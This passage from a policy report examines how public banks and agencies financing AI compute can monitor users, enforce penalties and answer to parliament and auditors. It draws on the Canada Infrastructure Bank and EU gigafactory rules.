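| Did the machines have an internet connection? | Network settings and traffic | An independent test of the isolation |
| What was the model for? | Very little, if the data is encrypted | The user's own documents |
| Is the model dangerous? | Nothing reliable | Tests by specialists |

Suppose a customer uses 5,000 chips for 60 days. The operator can see that this is 7.2 million GPU-hours, enough to slightly exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk if the chips are H100s. It may also be able to tell from the traffic between chips that they are all working on one job. But the operator will find it hard to distinguish a weather model from a language model without looking more closely at the customer's work.

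The agency should use the records to decide whom to question, such as a user who reported a small test but ran 5,000 chips for two months. The records won't reveal dangerous projects that need little computing time, so the agency still needs the questions on its application form.

Random checks help with smaller users. If an auditor picks 20 of 200 users at random each quarter, each user has about a 34% chance of being inspected at least once in a year. The auditor can inspect the ten largest users every quarter.

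### Should a safety institute do the checking?

A specialist body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could test models on a development bank's behalf, and its staff would have no stake in the loan. The World Bank's approval culture suggests that this independence matters, because people whose careers depend on completing deals are poor judges of whether those deals are safe.

But an institute that polices contracts may find it harder to do its other work. Developers who volunteer their models for testing could become less open with the institute if a bad result meant losing their computing time. Checking the identity of every university user would also waste its experts' time on routine work.

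CAO had independent investigators who usually did careful work, but it could not make the IFC act on their findings. An institute that could only advise the bank would have the same problem. The Review Team proposed that IFC managers respond to each finding with a time-bound plan within 40 working days, and that the board approve the plan. For compute, 40 working days is far too long, because a customer using all 25,000 chips in the smallest first-phase EU gigafactory could pass the EU's threshold in 12 days.

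The work should probably be divided by skill. An ordinary auditor can check the operator's records, while the institute tests only models in the highest-risk tier. If either finds a serious breach, the agency should have to pause the user's work at once and decide within three days whether to extend the pause. In a three-day pause, a user with 1,000 chips loses 72,000 GPU-hours, worth £144,000 at £2 an hour. If the suspicion proves wrong, the agency should give those hours back.

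It should also judge users by what they could have known at the time, as CAO does with the IFC's staff. Otherwise, it could punish a researcher for an honest mistake if their model turned out to have an unexpected ability.

### Which penalties are credible

A penalty deters a company only if the company believes the public body will impose it. That depends on how much the penalty would harm the public.

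| Penalty | Who bears the cost | Credible after the money is spent? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nobody, unless the agency publishes it | Only if a harsher penalty can follow |
| Suspension of computing time | The user, and the operator if the user stops paying | Yes for public hours; doubtful for a main tenant |
| Early repayment | The borrower, and the bank if the borrower fails | Only if the borrower can find the money |
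| Takeover of the facility | The owners, the users and the public | Rarely |

Suspension is the most useful penalty against a user. The agency can stop public hours immediately, restart them just as fast and give them to somebody else in the meantime. Suspending a commercial customer is harder because the operator will hesitate to lose the revenue. A customer with 5,000 chips pays about €7.2 million a month at €2 per chip-hour. The contract should require the operator to obey a pause order and protect it from lawsuits by the customer.

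A main tenant may be almost impossible to suspend. If CoreWeave had to stop work in Scotland and withheld its rent, DataVita might default on its loans. The National Wealth Fund would then have to pay out on its guarantee, and so bear the cost of a penalty meant for CoreWeave.

Demanding repayment has a similar problem. In the earlier example of an eight-year loan for €100 million of chips, the borrower owes €60 million after two years, but the chips would sell for only €42 million. If the bank's demand bankrupts the borrower, the bank could lose €18 million. A financially strong borrower can borrow elsewhere and repay, which may free it from the conditions. The threat is even weaker for some IFC loans to banks. Many of these loans count towards the capital that the borrowing bank holds to absorb losses, and the IFC usually cannot demand them back early, even if the borrower breaks environmental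 rules.

A takeover lets the lender replace the operator. It might be necessary if an operator repeatedly let thieves copy its customers' models. But a bank cannot run a data centre, so it needs another company to do so. If the 25,000 chips of the smallest EU gigafactory stood idle for a month during the handover, users would lose 18 million GPU-hours. The bank should choose the replacement before it signs the loan, or the operator will not take the threat of a takeover seriously.

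None of these penalties can retrieve a model that a user has already copied to another machine. For the riskiest projects, the agency could require training on an isolated cluster and release the finished model only after the institute had tested it. Some developers will refuse these terms, but they would let the agency withhold a dangerous model before the user could copy it.

The Review Team suggested that borrowers set aside money or buy insurance before a project starts, to cover harm that appears late. If a borrower refused to repair the damage, the IFC could draw on these funds until two years after the risky activities ended. A compute lender could ask an operator for a similar bond to pay for the response to a break-in, though no bond would cover the damage from a major AI accident.

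### Why advance purchase keeps more leverage

An agency that agrees in advance to buy computing time normally pays as it receives the hours, so it still holds most of the money when it discovers a breach. In the earlier example, the agency agreed to buy 10 million GPU-hours a year for five years at €2.50 each. After two years it has paid €50 million and still controls €75 million, whereas a bank that paid out a loan at the start no longer controls any of its money.

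Withholding a payment also costs the agency less than calling in a loan. But cancelling the contract can backfire when chips are scarce. If the market price has risen to €3, the operator would earn an extra €5 million a year by selling the hours to someone else. The contract should instead let the agency keep its hours at a lower price after a breach.

The size of the cut depends on how likely the agency is to notice. Suppose the operator would save €2 million a year by neglecting its checks. Neglect does not pay if:

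chance of detection × penalty > €2 million

A 10% price cut for a year costs the operator €2.5 million, so the agency needs more than an 80% chance of catching violations to deter them. A 30% cut costs €7.5 million, so a chance of about 27% is enough. Good inspections allow smaller penalties, which the agency is more likely to impose.

Smaller penalties also make the project easier to finance, because banks lend against the payments they are sure of. The EU gigafactory in the earlier example could borrow about €1.1 billion against its public contracts. If a breach could cut the contract payments by 30%, cautious banks might lend only €770 million. If the cut were capped at 10%, they might lend €990 million.

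Advance purchase loses its advantage if the agency pays early. EuroHPC's guidance lets public buyers pay early when a bank guarantees a refund, but a guarantee that covers only undelivered hours doesn't help if the operator delivers every hour and ignores the safety rules. A buyer that pays early should make sure the guarantee also covers safety breaches, or withhold the final part of the price until an auditor has checked the year's records.

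## Making the bank answer to parliament, auditors and the public

An auditor can report problems in an operator's records to the agency that bought the computing time, but somebody also has to check the agency and the bank. A development bank that relies on repayments, bonds and guarantees doesn't have to ask parliament for money every year, as a ministry does, so it can go a long time without having to explain its decisions.

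### Who asks the questions

| Who checks | Main question | What they can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister who holds the shares | Does the bank follow its mandate? | Change its priorities; replace directors | Wants the bank to look successful |
| Parliament | Was the money worth spending? | Question the minister and the chief executive; change the law | Sees few confidential documents |
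| The state auditor | Are the figures right, and do the bank's controls work? | Read the contracts and publish findings | Often arrives years later |
| The financial supervisor | Could losses exceed the bank's capital? | Demand more capital or better controls | Does not ask who gets the computing time |
| People affected | Who gained, and who was harmed? | Complain, sue or go to the press | May not know that public money was involved |

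The minister is a poor substitute for parliament, auditors and the public, because a minister who sets the bank's priorities, appoints its board and defends its results in parliament has little reason to look for failures. Korea's Financial Services Commission has a similar conflict, because it supervises the country's banks and also encourages them to invest in the National Growth Fund, which it oversees. Germany keeps the two jobs further apart. Its banking supervisor, BaFin, checks how KfW manages risk but does not run KfW's programmes.

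The Canada Infrastructure Bank, created in 2017, reports to Parliament through the infrastructure minister. Its *Corporate Plan Summary 2026-27 to 2030-31* states that the Auditor General must also examine the bank's systems and practices at least once every ten years. The first examination is taking place in 2026–27, and Parliament is expected to receive the report in 2027. A ten-year interval may suit a lender to railways, but two generations of AI chips could be released and become obsolete in that time, so a compute lender should have its first full examination within three years of its first loan.

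### Three places to hide a loss

A guarantee costs nothing until a lender claims on it, so a government can take on a large risk without showing any spending. Canada's plan to help AI companies obtain 500 megawatts of compute could work this way. Scott reports that the government seems likely to group start-ups and guarantee that somebody will buy the computing time they have committed to.

The law firm Torys, in *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026), cites Brookfield's estimate that a large data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt, plus over $30 million per megawatt for computing equipment. At those prices, 500 megawatts would cost at least $20 billion. If the government guaranteed purchases worth a quarter of that, it would take on a $5 billion risk, but the budget might show no cost at the time.

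Borrowing outside the budget has a similar effect. Half of Korea's original 150 trillion won fund comes from government-guaranteed bonds. A 5% loss on the investments made with that half would be 3.75 trillion won, or about $2.8 billion. Taxpayers would ultimately be liable for it, although parliament had never voted to spend the money on those companies.

Commercial confidentiality can hide both kinds of loss. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer analyses public finances for Parliament. In 2021 the officer, Yves Giroux, told MPs that the Canada Infrastructure Bank had given his staff mostly information that was already public. The bank said it had to keep the rest confidential. Giroux replied that the law entitled his office to confidential commercial information. A trade union researcher who requested documents under Canada's freedom of information rules received them almost completely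 blacked out.

The bank later became more open with the Parliamentary Budget Officer. It supplied confidential data on individual projects, including the payments it expected to make, for the *Update on the Spending Outlook of the Canada Infrastructure Bank* (2025), which gives totals for each sector. A compute lender could adopt this arrangement from the start, because borrowers' good reasons for keeping some prices secret from competitors don't apply to an auditor.

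### Canada's promise of private money

The Canada Infrastructure Bank began with C$35 billion and a promise to attract private investors. According to New Democratic Party members of the parliamentary committee that later examined it, the prime minister and finance minister said each federal dollar would bring in as much as C$11. In Ontario Construction News' *House of Commons committee puts infrastructure bank on the chopping block*, Conservative MP Andrew Scheer remembered claims of two, four or even seven times the public money. Both accounts come from opponents of the bank, but attracting private money is part of the bank's legal purpose.

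Almost four years after its creation, the bank had announced 13 projects, completed the financing of two and paid out roughly 3% of its capital. Giroux said it had attracted no private money. The bank's managers disagreed. They counted pension funds and Alberta's irrigation districts as private partners, arguing that the money belonged to pensioners and farmers. Giroux followed the national statistics office, which classified those partners as government bodies.

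The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Canada Infrastructure Bank Spending Outlook* (2021) forecast that the bank would fall C$19 billion short of its target of paying out C$35 billion by 2027–28. To reach the target, the bank would have had to increase its payments by 61% a year.

*The Canada Infrastructure Bank*, a May 2022 report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities, made a single recommendation, to abolish the bank. Witnesses had complained about delays, secrecy and cost. The bank spent C$41–42 million a year running an office of 74 staff, or about C$560,000 per employee. The council of Mapleton, Ontario, had dropped a water project with the bank after concluding that it could pay for the work more cheaply itself.

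The witnesses disagreed about private investment, though. Some thought the bank should attract more of it, and others objected to having private investors in public infrastructure. One infrastructure company said that private money was already abundant and that the bank was crowding it out.

The Government of Canada (2022) refused to abolish the bank, noting that none of the witnesses cited in the report had asked for abolition and that the committee had relied on evidence from early 2021. By August 2022 the bank had approved C$7.6 billion, which the government said had attracted C$7.7 billion of private and institutional money. The complaint about old evidence was fair, but by the new figures the bank had attracted about one dollar of outside money for each public dollar, far below the C$11 that supporters had reportedly promised.

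The Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities later repeated its call to abolish the bank, citing "waste, inefficiency, and lack of transparency". The bank survived, and Parliament raised its capital to C$45 billion in March 2026.

### Is the bank still behind?

How close the bank gets to its original target depends on whether one counts money paid or money promised. In 2025 the Budget Officer projected that by 2027–28 the bank would pay out C$14.9 billion, or 43% of the target, and sign deals worth C$30.4 billion, or 87%. The payment figure was slightly lower than his 2021 forecast. The bank pays out a construction loan as the work proceeds, so payments are a better measure of how much is getting built, while signed deals are a better measure of how busy the bank is.

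According to the Budget Officer, the bank had committed C$15.9 billion by March 2025 to projects that also had C$9.7 billion of private money, or about 61 cents for each dollar from the bank. Public bodies, mostly provincial governments and their agencies, supplied two-thirds of what the bank's partners put in. The private share rose to 48% over the three years to March 2025.

The bank's own count is much higher. By December 2025 it reported C$25.1 billion of "private and institutional capital" alongside C$18.1 billion of its own, or C$1.39 for each dollar of its own. New deals cannot explain the whole difference, because all the partners' money, public and private, grew by only about C$7 billion between the two dates. Much of the rest is probably due to the category "institutional", which can include public pension funds. An honest report would list those funds separately so that readers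 could decide how to count them.

The bank also publishes several totals that answer different questions:

| Total by December 2025 | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost of the projects | C$54.6 billion | Everyone's money, including any that investors would have spent anyway |
| The bank's commitments | C$18.1 billion | What the bank has agreed to invest |
| Capital used | C$7.9 billion | What the bank has drawn from the sum Parliament set aside |
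| Net cost to the budget | C$0.28 billion | The cost that the government has recorded so far |

Dividing the first figure by the last gives almost C$200 of infrastructure for each dollar of public cost. Both figures may be correct, but the ratio doesn't measure how much of that infrastructure is due to the bank.

### The bank's defence

The bank argues that it was slow at first but now has a working model. Large projects take years, so results vary widely from year to year. Borrowers repay its loans, so the money can fund new projects, unlike grant money. Its rules require staff to give only the discount a project needs, and to turn down projects that can proceed on market terms. By late 2025, its investments had covered its running costs for five quarters.

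It also cites a KPMG study of C$8.2 billion of its investments, which found C$9.2 billion of direct private and institutional money and projected another C$32.5 billion from businesses that would use the infrastructure. An irrigation project, for example, might lead farmers to build processing plants. That wider benefit could be real, but it is a forecast, and farmers might have built some of those plants without the bank.

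Parts of this defence are strong. The bank made very few commitments while ministers had to approve its projects, and many more once they no longer had to. A lender that takes risks private banks refuse should also have some failures. But covering its running costs is an easy standard to meet, because the bank pays no interest on the money Parliament gives it. If the government borrowed that C$7.9 billion at 3%, the interest would be about C$237 million a year.

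It is also too early to know how much the Canada Infrastructure Bank will lose on its investments. In March 2026, the bank reported that only 13 of the 112 projects it had financed were complete (Canada Infrastructure Bank, 2026). It has set money aside against two troubled investments and expects more difficulties as projects mature.

### Canada adds AI to the list

In November 2025 the federal budget widened the bank's mandate to include data centres, although the government would not yet commit significant sums of its own to such projects (Hemmadi, 2025). The bank now plans to invest at least C$5 billion in "artificial intelligence and digital infrastructure". It expects to share the risk that demand for computing time will be lower than expected. By spring 2026 several proposals were going through its approval process.

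The bank's plan shows C$2.2 billion already invested towards that target, or 44%. Nearly all of this is unrelated to AI, because the category includes older loans for rural broadband. The Budget Officer counted C$2.15 billion of signed broadband deals by March 2025, before the bank's mandate covered AI.

The same categories could also hide spending on AI. The bank counts power supplies and grid upgrades for data centres as clean energy, so a large loan for a data centre's power plant might not appear under AI. Two other state lenders, Export Development Canada and the Business Development Bank of Canada, are working with compute companies too. In September 2025 the Parliamentary Budget Officer found that Canada had no timely, consolidated overview of its infrastructure spending, which makes it hard to add up what several public bodies have at stake in one project.

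Referrals between public bodies create another accountability gap. If the industry department refers a data centre to the bank and the project fails, the department can blame the bank for making the loan, and the bank can blame the department for sending the project. The department should publish a list of its referrals, and the bank should publish how many it accepted.

### What auditors found in Europe

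In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that the EU was very unlikely to meet its target of producing 20% of the world's microchips by 2030. The European Commission's own forecast was 11.7%. The Commission controlled only about 5% of the €86 billion the chip plan was supposed to raise, with the rest coming from member states and companies, so nobody could fairly hold it responsible for the whole target. A compute lender should promise results it controls, such as GPU-hours delivered, and leave goals for the country's standing in AI to politicians.

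A year earlier, the Court had examined the EU's support for AI and found that the Commission had increased its research spending but coordinated poorly with member states and did not adequately monitor what its AI investments achieved. Facilities for testing AI products were slow to start. Gigafactories will involve much larger sums, so EuroHPC should settle how to measure results before the first one opens.

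Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2017 on the Green Investment Bank, which the government had just sold to Macquarie. The bank had invested quickly, but its wider effect on the green finance market was harder to establish. Ministers had decided to sell it before anyone had determined whether it had achieved its purpose. A government should publish an independent evaluation before it sells or closes a compute lender, because a new owner would have little reason to help with one afterwards.

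### The EU's yearly audit of computing time

Article 12b(17)(l) of the Council of the European Union's gigafactory regulation creates a reporting duty specifically for public compute. Each gigafactory's hosting agreement must require the company hosting the machines to send EuroHPC's governing board, by 31 January each year, an audit report and data on how the Union's computing time was used in the previous financial year.

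If the financial year ends in December, the deadline means the board gets the figures within a month, early enough to change the next year's allocation. The same agreement must set out how to account for computing time, because an operator could otherwise count an hour when a chip was switched on but too faulty to use.

The duty has four gaps:

- It covers only the Union's computing time. In the smallest first-phase gigafactory, with 219 million GPU-hours a year, the Union's tenth would be about 22 million. Each member state has to agree its own audit rules, and the paragraph does not cover commercial customers' time.
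- It does not say who carries out the audit, so the contract needs to require an auditor with no other business with the operator.
- It does not require anyone to publish the report.
- It sets no penalty for a late or false report.

EuroHPC can use the contracts to close all four gaps. It should at least publish the Union's figures and require figures on national computing time in the same format, so that a researcher in Spain can compare a Spanish gigafactory with a German one.

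### A one-page yearly report

A compute lender could put the most important results on one page. The agency that allocates the hours would supply some of the figures and the operator others, and the state auditor would check a sample. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Entry | This year | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours delivered | 32 million of the 34 million bought | Count faulty chips, or supply older ones |
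| Use rate | 80% of delivered hours | Run pointless jobs; count booked hours as used |
| Price against the market | £2.10 an hour; similar contracts cost £1.90 | Compare with list prices that large customers never pay |
| Share by type of user | Universities 45%, start-ups 35%, public bodies 15%, large companies 5% | Count a large company's subsidiary as a start-up |
| Largest borrowers | Five groups owe 70% of £1.5 billion | List companies with the same owner separately |
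| Ministerial directions | One formal order; three recorded contacts about named projects | Apply pressure where nobody keeps a record |
| Losses and guarantees | £12 million lost; £600 million guaranteed, with an expected cost of £24 million | Postpone repayments so that a bad loan never counts as a default |
| Safety breaches | Four found in 60 inspections; three resolved | Inspect less often, or choose easy sites |

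The entries are more useful when read together. In this example, the agency paid £67.2 million for 32 million hours, but users needed only 25.6 million of them, so each hour used cost about £2.63. A report that gave only the price of £2.10 per hour would make the contract look better than it was.

GPU-hours delivered is probably the hardest entry to fake, because users can compare the operator's records with their own. The use rate is much easier to inflate. If managers earn a bonus for keeping it above 90%, they will run jobs on idle chips whether or not anyone needs the results. The auditor can ask a random sample of users what their jobs produced. Parliament should not treat the highest use rate as the best result.

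The number of safety breaches is the figure in the report most likely to mislead. If the agency halves its inspections from 60 to 30 and finds two breaches instead of four, the report will show a 50% fall even though safety hasn't improved. The report must therefore give the number of inspections beside the number of breaches. Even with both figures, a rise in breaches may mean that inspectors have got better at finding them, and if a minister punishes the agency for the rise, staff will learn to find fewer.

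Market prices should come from a source outside the bank, such as quotes that the auditor collects for contracts of the same length and size. Alongside losses, the page should list every loan whose terms the bank has relaxed, since future defaults are likely to be among them.

Changing definitions can make a bank's results hard to compare over time. Canada raised its bank's broadband target from C$1 billion to C$3 billion, then folded broadband into the new AI and digital category. After the first change, the Budget Officer compared results with both the old and new targets. A compute lender should likewise report its results under both the old and new definitions for three years after any change.

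### When a question becomes pressure

An MP who asks why the bank has not yet approved a data centre in her constituency is holding it to account, but she may also be lobbying for a loan. A committee that demands the file on a pending application can put the same pressure on the bank as a phone call from a minister. But if the bank disclosed nothing, it could favour whomever it liked.

Reporting after the decision eases much of this conflict. Parliament can examine a deal as harshly as it wants once it can no longer affect who gets the money. The bank could release information in stages:

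| When | Who sees it | What the bank releases |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | The public | The borrower, amount, purpose and any ministerial direction |
| Within a month | The auditor, in confidence | The full contract and the evidence that private finance was not available |
| Every year | The public | The one-page report, with the number of refusals and the main reasons |
| After three years | The public | The interest rate, fees and price of computing time |

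Three years is long enough to protect most commercial secrets in this business. If computing time gets 25% cheaper each year, a price of £2 an hour falls to about 84p in that time, so a competitor would learn very little from the old contract. Firms whose applications failed should be able to stay anonymous, or some good firms will not apply.

Later reporting cannot undo a bad 15-year guarantee, so parliament should vote in advance on a ceiling for the bank's total loans and guarantees, and on the largest amount it may risk on one borrower. These limits apply to every borrower and do not require MPs to choose projects. The auditor should also stay out of decisions on individual deals, because an auditor who has approved a loan will find it awkward to criticise that loan later.

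Parliament can also judge too soon. Betermier warns that people expect quick returns from infrastructure banks whose purpose is to lend patiently, and Canada's committee called for the bank's abolition on evidence from its first four years. A compute lender deserves some patience too, but less than a bank funding a railway that may take a decade to attract passengers, because the chips in an unused data centre lose much of their value within three years.
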